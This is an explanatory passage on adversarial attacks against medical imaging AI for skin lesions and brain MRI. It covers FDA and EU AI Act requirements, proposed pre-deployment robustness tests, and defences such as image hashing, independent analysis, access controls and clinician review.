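FDA reviewers seem to be asking more cybersecurity questions specific to AI devices. The law firm Hogan Lovells, which advises companies on FDA submissions, describes a "dramatic increase" in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* but gives no counts. Some of the questions are about products that don't connect to the internet. The firm's examples cover poisoned training data, data management and access to personal data, so it isn't clear how often the FDA asks about altered images.

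### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, and the article explicitly names adversarial examples. Software that diagnoses skin cancer or measures brain tumours will usually count as high-risk, because EU device law normally requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

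Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's recommendations set a minimum robust accuracy or a perturbation budget. A single number would be hard to choose, because a budget means different things depending on how the images are scaled, and a weak attack would let almost any network pass. Regulators could instead require companies to report the results of a specified set of tests, which would at least let hospitals compare products.

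### What a test before deployment should report

A useful test would cover the whole product, from the file the camera or scanner saves to the output the doctor sees. It would state which attacker each result applies to and give errors in terms a doctor can use.

| Condition | Skin-lesion tool | Brain-MRI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | Melanomas missed, harmless lesions flagged | Volume error for each structure or tumour part, growths missed |
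| Worst case among ordinary changes | The same, plus diagnoses reversed | The same, plus change in volume between repeat scans |
| Attacker who can reach only the lens or the file | The same, with the attacker's access stated | The same, for one altered sequence and for all of them |
| Attacker with the network's parameters | The same, for several budgets | The same, for attacks that aim at a believable wrong volume |
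| Doctor using the tool | Wrong answers that the doctor accepts | Wrong outlines that the doctor accepts |

The last two brain tests would be mostly new. For the first of these, the tester would have the attack aim for a target volume of one structure, say 20% below the true one, instead of a lower Dice score, and penalise any change to the other structures. It would be reassuring if this attack failed, even if an ordinary one could still corrupt the segmentation.

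The test set must be large enough to reveal rare errors. If an attack on 200 correctly classified melanomas causes no misses, the true miss rate could still be nearly 2%. The images should also come from several places. The FDA suggests that three geographically separate US sites may be appropriate for validating an AI-enabled device, and asks for separate results by equipment, such as the brand of camera.

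### Protections outside the network

A hospital can block some attacks without changing the neural network. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the camera or scanner store a hash of every image as soon as it creates one. A hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one pixel slightly gives a different code. Before the network analyses an image, a program computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one. If the device also signs the hash with a secret key, an attacker can't replace both the image and its hash. The FDA also recommends cryptographic checks on incoming data, and warns that the simple checksums many devices use to catch transmission errors don't stop deliberate changes.

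Such a check would catch every pixel attack made after capture, however small, without reducing accuracy on genuine images. Ordinary processing also changes the hash, though, so a hospital has to keep the original file or have each trusted program sign its own output. The check can't detect anything that happened before the camera took the picture. Finlayson and colleagues make this point about adversarial patches, and it also applies to lens stickers. A clinic could look for stickers by photographing a colour card each morning, since the dots should show clearly on a plain background.

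A signature helps less if the attacker owns the camera, as the dishonest dermatologist does. Finlayson and colleagues suggest sending raw images to an independent organisation for analysis, under rules like those for handling blood and tissue samples in US laboratories. Neither the doctor nor the insurer would then control the image between capture and result. Finlayson and colleagues concede that introducing this across a healthcare system would be an immense task.

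Access controls limit who can alter files and how much an outsider can learn about the network. The FDA recommends giving each user only the access their job requires and keeping logs that investigators can examine later. Query limits do nothing against transfer attacks, but they can be very effective against attacks that rely on the network's outputs. Koga and Takemoto's full search needed at least 5 million queries, which would take more than 13 years at 1,000 a day.

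Human review works best when the doctor can check the result against the image. For a brain tumour, the software should show the outline on the current scan beside the previous scan, not just report a volume. For a skin lesion, the doctor should record an opinion before seeing the network's result, and a suspicious-looking lesion should go to biopsy even if the network classifies it as benign. That rule would limit the harm when the network misses a melanoma, whether because of an attack, a greasy lens or an ordinary error.
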